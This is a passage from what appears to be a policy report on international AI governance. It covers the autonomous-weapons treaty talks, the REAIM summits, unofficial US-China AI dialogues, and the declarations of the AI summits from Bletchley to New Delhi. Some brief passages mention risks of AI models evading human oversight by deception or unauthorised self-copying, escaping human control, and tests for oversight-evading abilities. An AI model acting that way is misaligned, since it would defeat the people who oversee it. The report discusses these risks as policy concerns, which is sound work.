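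### Ways around the block

The Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed its own two-tier rules in May 2021. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. The second would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and limit where, for how long and on what scale they operate. A person would also need to be able to step in and switch them off. The rules would allow a naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, but not an autonomous drone sent to hunt for gunmen in a town.

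The CCW draft also had two tiers, but it is hard to say how much the ICRC influenced this, because France, Germany and other governments made their own two-tier proposals. The draft omitted the ICRC's most ambitious idea, the ban on targeting people. Its prohibition covered weapons that existing law already forbids.

Governments that wanted a treaty also held regional conferences, where no single objector could block a statement. Costa Rica hosted the first in February 2023, with help from a local foundation, and more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty. Similar meetings followed in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. In April 2024 Austria hosted representatives of 144 states in Vienna. These meetings included countries outside the CCW but could not give anyone a mandate to negotiate.

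In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria and its allies took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on governments' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
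| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the CCW elements |
| October 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to CCW negotiations |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. The other opponents in the 2026 vote were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The large majorities overstate support for a treaty, because the 2026 resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which a government could support while hoping for voluntary guidelines. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed support for a binding instrument.

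### The September 2026 forum

On 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches, ministers and campaigners met at Nigeria House in New York. The meeting's sponsors were the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, together with the ICRC, the UN human rights office, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Nelson Mandela founded The Elders, a group of former leaders, in 2007. FLI researches and campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

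*Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) is the Future of Life Institute's account of an event it organised. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the November Review Conference must decide to begin negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, wanted rules that would also assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the text agreed earlier that month was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, also spoke.

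FLI claims that more than 70 states had said they were willing to negotiate a legally binding instrument. But Automated Decision Research, which also favours a treaty, notes that some of the 76 states willing to negotiate had not explicitly supported a binding instrument.

Three weeks later four of the six sponsoring governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Mexico) joined Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in proposing a new CCW protocol. Their plan calls for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser, said that states were responding to a joint appeal that the ICRC's president and Guterres had renewed in August.

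The outsiders may have helped with timing and publicity, but they probably didn't create the proposal, because Austria and Brazil, with Chile, had already proposed treaty negotiations in 2018. Most of the governments and organisations at the forum agreed with one another. Neither the United States nor Russia was a sponsor, and a public event calling for a treaty probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

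### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a slower version of the seven states' plan, with 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028. A clear majority supported his proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

Russia held up the first day of the conference by objecting to the agenda. Before the conference, diplomats had expected it to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, 2026). The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

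The most detailed account of the final bargaining is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his information came from delegates in the corridors. In his account, the supporters gave up one commitment after another:

| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
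| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

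Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the concessions on the type of protocol could not have won him over, because he objected to the word "negotiate". Supporters did obtain an end date, but by then they had weakened nearly everything else.

The conference accepted the last version before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. That total was equal to more than three quarters of the number of CCW parties, but it wasn't enough under a consensus rule.

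Russia and the United States both opposed a binding mandate, and both had weakened the September text, but the reported objections in the last hours came from Russia. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 wording if Russia had, since it did not need to reveal its answer while Russia was refusing.

Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland and Nakamitsu have a small point, because the group has moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. But Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028.

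### Why some governments object

The United States and Russia argue that the law of war already governs these weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whether a person or a computer aims the weapon. Le Poidevin reports that India and Turkey have backed the American preference for guidelines over a treaty. The United States also argued in a 2018 paper to the expert group that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. If that is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

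Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much open, such as how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised and what a commander must understand about its software before launching it. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the commander remains accountable and that a machine cannot be. She also considers it morally wrong to let an algorithm decide whom to kill, however good the technology becomes. This argument is separate from the one about accuracy, and a government that judges weapons by how many civilians they kill may not accept it.

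Defining the weapons is a second problem. Some air defences already select and fire at incoming missiles once a crew has switched them on, so a broad definition would cover weapons that many treaty supporters own. But a narrow definition might cover almost no weapons. In 2018, for example, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, which few armies would want. The September 2026 definition reduces this problem, although governments still disagree about how much human control to require.

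The last objection is that a treaty without the major military powers would restrain the wrong countries. Russia has described its position as balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. A state that fears Russian drones may not want to give up its own. Autonomy is particularly useful when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, as often happens in Ukraine.

This is the hardest objection to answer for campaigners who want to leave the CCW and repeat the landmine process. Anna Hehir of FLI points out that autonomous weapons can be easy to buy or build. Unlike with frontier models, then, a coalition of willing states could include many of the producers, which helps the campaigners' case. But her examples of possible users include criminal groups and other non-state actors, which would not sign a treaty.

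### The REAIM summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence and logistics. They end in non-binding declarations, which governments can decline to endorse without blocking anyone else.

| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
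| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

Governments ran the summits, but researchers and companies took part. The Dutch government also set up an independent expert commission, which published recommendations in September 2025. The Seoul text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the text, but two months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in their own statement.

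By 2026 REAIM had lost both leading AI powers and more than 40 per cent of its endorsements, even though voluntary texts are meant to attract governments that will not accept a treaty. The United States declined to endorse a non-binding declaration in A Coruña, and nine months later it was recommending non-binding guidelines in Geneva.

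## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts since 2019

Before Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, American and Chinese experts had privately agreed on the same principle in one of many unofficial dialogues on AI. These dialogues continued while relations between the two governments got worse. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Participants and journalists have described three series in some detail.

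### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards Brookings asked the centre's head, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. By January 2025, when the organisers discussed their work publicly in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), they had held 11 rounds, some online during the pandemic.

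Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. Each country was building up military AI with little idea of what the other intended, which could lead to a conflict neither wanted. He also thought rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and spread from there, so AI rules might do the same.

Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's head of policy, led the American team in later rounds. The Chinese team draws on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest founded, have paid for the meetings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the venues as neutral countries, but the ninth round took place in Munich, and Germany is a NATO member.

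For the first few years the organisers published nothing, which Meserole believes helped participants to trust one another. But Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, the Tsinghua side's account, say the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. That makes the dialogue close to a mixed one.

The dialogue also lasted longer than some official channels. China suspended military and climate talks with the United States in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Xiao and Zhu say the two teams kept up two meetings a year even when relations were at their lowest. But Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre, admitted in the 2025 discussion that each new round of sanctions made the dialogue harder and that political tension had limited what it achieved.

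Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood a subject. Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. These memos made it harder to justify cutting corners by claiming that the other side did not understand the danger, but they could not stop a government that understood the danger from rushing ahead.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote scenarios for the teams to discuss. In a typical one, an unidentified country's AI-enabled weapon causes an accident during a crisis. Participants can discuss how to stop the crisis escalating without defending their own side. The two teams took turns supplying scenarios, and Schneider noticed that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. The organisers later moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

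The glossary took more time. Participants had found that they used the same words to mean different things, so they set up a working group on terminology. The working group's first six entries included "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". Xiao was encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after what she called ten years of difficult discussions.

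Accounts of the result differ. Xiao and Zhu report consensus on 25 terms, with some remaining disagreement over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Brookings says that for the first six terms, the teams compared their governments' published definitions rather than trying to find a shared one. Such a comparison may be more useful to a diplomat than a shared definition, because a diplomat needs to know what the other side will mean by a word in a draft. The teams published the glossary in August 2024. Members of both delegations also wrote a set of papers together, which Sisson introduces in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

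### The INHR meetings

INHR, a non-governmental organisation, has run a second series of dialogues, which took up AI in about 2018 and has concentrated on how militaries test autonomous weapons. Two American participants described the series to DefenseScoop shortly before a meeting in May 2024 and asked it to publish nothing until the meeting was over. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was a former senior official who declined to be named. The resulting article, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, names neither INHR nor a funder.

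The former official said Chinese participants tended to begin with broad principles, so the Americans used case exercises to show where those principles were insufficient. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land". Green-Land says its algorithm made a mistake, but Blue-Land has no reason to believe this unless Green-Land can show how it tested the weapon beforehand. According to the official, the exercise convinced the Chinese participants that they would have to discuss technical detail.

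The group then tried to write standards for testing. Neither government would let the other investigate an accident involving its forces, so the draft covered how a country should investigate its own accidents and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. Shanahan said the work on definitions had also been slow, because the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down what they meant.

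Some sessions went badly. The former official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, then asked whether that meant one dead American. The Chinese official may have been joking. If he was serving at the time, the dialogue was mixed rather than purely unofficial.

The Americans met Pentagon officials before they left for Thailand and planned to brief them again afterward. They hoped to finish the testing standards there and then discuss the use of generative AI in making chemical and biological weapons. Neither participant claimed that either country's armed forces had adopted anything from the series.

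### AI companies in Geneva

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work on Middle Eastern conflicts, invited the companies that build the most capable models to meet Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere attended. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore summarised its report in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, which made it harder to accuse them of running a private foreign policy.

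One participant argued that international safety standards would require an agreement among these developers, and that others would follow if they reached one. Developers can also change their own practices without waiting for a treaty. But the headline is misleading about who attended, because the Chinese participants the article identifies came from Tsinghua and other state institutions, and it names no Chinese company. A promise from American developers would therefore have had no obvious Chinese counterpart.

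| | Brookings and Tsinghua | INHR | Shaikh Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks began | October 2019 | About 2018 | July 2023 |
| Western participants | Think-tank experts, former officials | Former officials, technical experts | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere |
| Chinese participants | Academics, former officials | Experts with close government ties | Tsinghua, other state institutions |
| Named funders | Berggruen, Minderoo | None | None |
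| Main subject | Military AI | Testing of autonomous weapons | Safety of advanced models |
| Known products | Glossary, joint papers | Draft testing standards | None |

### The official meeting of May 2024

In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to start official talks on AI. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been on the leaders' agenda without the unofficial dialogues, because the subject was so complicated that officials first had to get comfortable with it. This is plausible, but the source is anonymous and was describing the value of his or her own work.

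The organisers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue expected different agendas for the official meeting. In the weeks before it, Brookings recommended that the governments discuss military AI, attacks on infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes. Xiao and Zhu thought military AI would probably be too sensitive, especially in an American election year, and expected a broader conversation about governance.

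The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology, led the American side. China sent Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Xu and Sun (2024) say in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that the governments had agreed to discuss their concerns and explain their domestic approaches to AI risk.

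Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the talks went wrong because the Americans wanted to discuss the danger of AI escaping human control, which the Chinese treated as an academic question (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese turned instead to American export controls, which they saw as an attempt to hold their country back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thought Xi and his foreign minister sincerely wanted talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

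Even sympathetic experts were similarly far apart on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities), which the American delegation had chosen to emphasise. Ryan Hass said in the 2025 Brookings discussion that his Chinese colleagues had been more sceptical about it. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, did not expect current methods to produce it. Dong Ting of Tsinghua pointed out that Chinese start-ups had to earn money quickly, so they concentrated on practical applications. Xiao added that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about the question among themselves.

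Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested as they seemed. He believes their companies lacked the computing power to compete at the frontier. On the Brookings podcast, Hass blamed poor preparation. The two explanations are compatible, since better preparation might have revealed that the Chinese delegation had come to talk about chips.

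In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, said bilateral AI talks might stop altogether. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 the two governments had gone more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

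### Who deserves credit for the Lima statement?

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement is not legally binding and has no means of verification. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. A military could still use AI to interpret a radar warning or draw up the options from which a president chooses. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

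Brookings has reasonable evidence that its experts agreed before the governments did that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Its article on laying the groundwork, published seven months before the presidents endorsed this principle in Lima, states that both teams had already agreed on it. In January 2025 Kahl said the dialogue's participants were proud of the endorsement, but he did not claim that they had caused it. Forrest did attribute the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary. The dates make this less likely, because the governments had already been negotiating for months when the glossary came out in August 2024.

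Sullivan says the statement took more than a year of negotiation, so official work must have begun by the autumn of 2023. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) likewise credits a year of "grinding diplomacy". Kimmel mentions a government working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. Concordia AI credits the Geneva meeting, although Sullivan describes that meeting separately from the nuclear negotiation. Sullivan has an obvious interest in emphasising the diplomacy he supervised, but he was much better placed than the experts to know where the text came from.

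The principle was easy to think of, since hardly anyone wants a computer to decide on nuclear war. He attributes the delay to China's distrust of American proposals and to Russia's opposition to similar language elsewhere, which meant that agreeing with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow. A dialogue between experts could not remove the second obstacle. The leaders' last meeting before Biden left office may have helped by giving officials a deadline.

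If experts agree on an obvious principle before their governments do, that is only weak evidence that the experts influenced them. Suppose experts who had met for five years were 90 per cent likely to agree on the principle if they were influencing their governments, and 80 per cent likely if they were not. Their agreement would then raise the probability of influence from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. A dated memo in which an official adopted the experts' wording would be much stronger evidence, but neither government has published one.

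The dialogue may have made Chinese officials less likely to see the proposal as a trap. The Tsinghua team sent reports to its government, so officials could have learned from their own experts that the Americans had discussed the idea seriously for years. That would be a contribution, though a smaller one than writing the text or persuading Xi to accept it.

### Advice on people and topics

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the guide by Guest and colleagues in October 2023, just after the second Shaikh Group meeting. The guide suggests avoiding military applications because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. In the two older dialogues, Brookings, Tsinghua and INHR deliberately chose military AI, but the difference in practice is smaller than it looks, since their exercises were mostly about accidents that would harm both sides.

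Guest and colleagues want participants to treat the meeting as a joint investigation rather than a negotiation. They recommend that facilitators supply technical findings and point out when people are talking past each other. If the full group can't agree, smaller working groups may find a position that everyone can share. The guide also recommends non-partisan funding, but outsiders can't check this when a dialogue doesn't disclose its funders.

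Participants should explain at the start how little influence they have over their own institutions. Otherwise, a researcher who argues for caution may look dishonest when her employer releases a risky model the following month. As a compromise on secrecy, the guide suggests that organisers publish only some participants' names, which gives the event some credibility while protecting the others.

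*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes between the risk that participants spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and the risk that they reveal how capable a country's systems already are. Discussing safety can accidentally spread dangerous knowledge. For example, one common safety technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it easier to control but also more useful, including to a rival's armed forces. Merely describing what a company is investing in can reveal a country's capabilities. If an adversary learns of a weakness in AI systems that run critical infrastructure, it might attack those systems.

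They therefore recommend discussing subjects that involve few technical secrets, such as how developers assess a model's risks before release, how national regulations have worked, and which red lines both countries might accept. Some technical work also seems fairly safe to share, including ways to detect abnormal behavior in a system or discourage it from seeking power. Guest and Williams would even share details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight.

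It is less clear whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous. It does in one model that Guest and Williams cite, but in a later model it does so only when a small lead greatly increases a developer's chance of winning. Guest and Williams conclude that ordinary national security is a firmer reason for caution than any theory about racing.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

Chinese participants are often close to the state, and the organisers do little to deny it. A former vice foreign minister helped to found the Tsinghua dialogue. The Americans in the INHR series assume that someone at each meeting is collecting intelligence on them. A former official told DefenseScoop that this was acceptable because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing, and an intelligence report would deliver it faster. Many of the Americans are former officials who also brief their old colleagues.

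That reply works for messages going to Beijing, but it does less to show that Chinese participants are candid in what they say back. Their public disagreement about artificial general intelligence suggests that they don't all follow one script, but that was a fairly safe subject to disagree about. Schneider also noted an imbalance on military AI, where the United States had published its policies but the dialogue still lacked comparable Chinese statements.

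Other critics worry about theft. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve stealing intellectual property. He was talking about official contacts, but the concern applies at least as strongly to meetings attended by a developer's scientists. Choosing topics carefully and setting ground rules can reduce the risk but not remove it, since a participant may deliberately disclose something to build trust. Companies can still talk to Chinese experts without giving them access to their systems. Anthropic sent staff to Geneva in 2023 but later refused, according to Semafor, to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model.

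Supporters answer that Americans also learn from the dialogues. Former officials made the same argument for official talks in 2026, saying the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But the argument is awkward for a convenor to use, because a Chinese critic could quote it as a reason not to take part.

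Talks may also become a substitute for action. Kimmel says some American hawks believe that China uses long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes, and he accepts that both governments may sometimes want to talk and do nothing. In the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman replied that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake and that the talks are meant to give governments better ideas. Hass said that progress had come in sudden steps after meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test because an organiser can always say that the next step is coming.

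People in these dialogues may be too hopeful about what governments will do with their ideas. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups generally thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly every subject. Kimmel found the respondents mainly through personal contacts, so the poll is only suggestive.

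Sullivan considers unofficial dialogues valuable but no substitute for direct talks between governments. Xiao defends them by arguing that think tanks can prepare while governments are not ready to talk. Yet in the Chinese version of her 2026 article, published by Tsinghua CISS, she writes that experts have already discussed many of the technical issues and that the main obstacle is now political. If she is right, further expert meetings will achieve little unless the two governments use what the earlier ones produced.

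## AI summits and United Nations forums, 2023–2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026 the United States and China held only one official meeting with each other on AI, but both took part in four international AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted the others. Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. In July 2026 the United Nations opened its own AI forum for all 193 members.

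Governments convened these meetings and controlled the final wording. Scientists supplied a shared account of the risks, companies made their own promises, and campaigners commented on drafts when they could get them.

### How a summit produces a text

The host government writes a draft and sends it to the other governments a few weeks before the summit. Their officials ask for changes, and the host revises it. By the time leaders arrive, the main decision left is which governments will sign.

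The Paris summit of February 2025 is unusually well documented because the European Commission needed the approval of EU member states before it could endorse the summit's statement. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), on 2 December 2024 the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate. Their officials discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission sent them the final version on 4 February. They had to extend the approval deadline twice. They finished at 7:09 p.m. on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

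The summit date therefore puts more pressure on officials than on leaders. A government with doubts has to decide quickly whether to hold up everyone else over a detail. Italy approved the Paris statement but added a note that it might not join one of the projects, because it had seen too few details.

A copy dated 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost identical to the version that the AI Action Summit published. Among the few changes, the organisers removed a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. The sentence probably referred to a working group that had spent seven months on the subject. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, list its members as 29 states, six international organisations, seven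 technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group gave outsiders a place in the preparations, but the organisers cut this brief reference to its work from the leaders' statement.

The India summit followed a similar timetable a year later. The Commission gave notice in mid-January 2026 that it would enter discussions, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February, delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The copy the Council circulated three days later had the same wording, with the number of countries left blank.

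India then spent the summit collecting signatures. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed publication of the summit statement by a day because he had just over 70 signatories and hoped for more than 80 (eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026)). In the end, 91 countries and international organisations signed.

| Summit | Endorsed by | US | UK | China | Main step on safety |
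|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Study frontier risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Seek thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | No | No | Yes | "Note" earlier commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recognise a voluntary library of tools |

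### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories mainly promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own safety policies, allowing for differences in national law. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024, but the declaration did not require any government to impose restrictions or carry out inspections.

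The declaration mattered mostly because the United States and China both endorsed the same description of the danger. They did so on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The timing is another sign that officials had settled the wording in advance.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing new models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. Britain and South Korea had in effect used both a broad declaration that China could sign and a coalition of willing states that went a little further without it.

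The Seoul leaders promised closer cooperation between their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test AI models. Ministers from a larger group then tried to define which risks were severe. Their examples, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), were a model that helps terrorists or other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The scientists who drafted red lines in Beijing had also named deception and autonomous replication, although the ministers did not mention the scientists.

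The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on thresholds at which such risks would become severe. The British hosts announced this in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, but the ministers themselves stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. China joined the discussion but did not sign.

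### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies made more specific promises than any government did. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Zhipu signed although the Chinese government had not endorsed the ministers' statement. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that other organisations had joined by February 2025.

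Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes how the framework should work. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explains which safeguards will keep the risks below them. If no safeguards can do that, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

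Other promises concern accountability. A company must give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the framework, and explain how outsiders are involved in checking it. It must also tell the public how it is applying the framework, but it can withhold details if disclosing them would increase the risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justifies. It can give those details privately to its home government.

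The main weakness of the commitments is that each company chooses its own thresholds. Suppose that, in a test, a model raises the share of novices who can complete a step towards a biological weapon from 10 to 25 per cent. A company that has promised to act if a model doubles the success rate must add safeguards or withhold the model, while one that has promised to act only when half of novices succeed can release it unchanged without breaking its word. Under the commitments, companies should consult their governments and other trusted bodies on thresholds, but nobody can reject a threshold or penalise a company for ignoring one.

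### Paris and New Delhi

France widened the agenda to include jobs, culture, energy and AI for the public interest. The Paris statement covered safety in one short paragraph. It also announced plans to study AI's effects on energy use and employment, and a platform to support public interest AI, with nine founding countries.

An early, stronger draft of that paragraph, seen by the regulatory news service MLex, committed governments to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul. In the published statement, governments only "note" those promises. The organisers also dropped a reference to the network of AI safety institutes. The published statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

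Outsiders learned of this shortly before the summit, when Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January. Experts told the newsletter that the draft was a "wasted opportunity". Little time was left to change the text, since the EU's member states received the final version on 4 February.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement in Paris. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain did sign other agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity.

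According to the Law Gazette, the US gave no official reason for refusing to sign the summit declaration, and the US and UK apparently refused for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* cites reports that the Americans disliked the words "sustainable and inclusive". If those reports are right, the leading AI power rejected the declaration over its wording, even though it required almost nothing of governments.

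India found wording for its summit declaration that nearly everyone could accept. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists the United States, China, the EU and every G7 country among the endorsers. They "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a collection of successful AI applications and a guide to training workers. The draft of 13 February uses "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the word "safety".

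That omission was partly deliberate. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of tools and tests, as the "Trusted AI Commons". The word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address, also disappeared. The EU reportedly endorsed the declaration while withholding support from projects it thought duplicated UN work. The phrase "take note" made this possible, because a government can take note of a project without joining or paying for it.

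### Meetings around the summits

Companies and researchers still wanted to discuss safety in Paris, but they had to find their own venues. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks that the participating organisations hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city.

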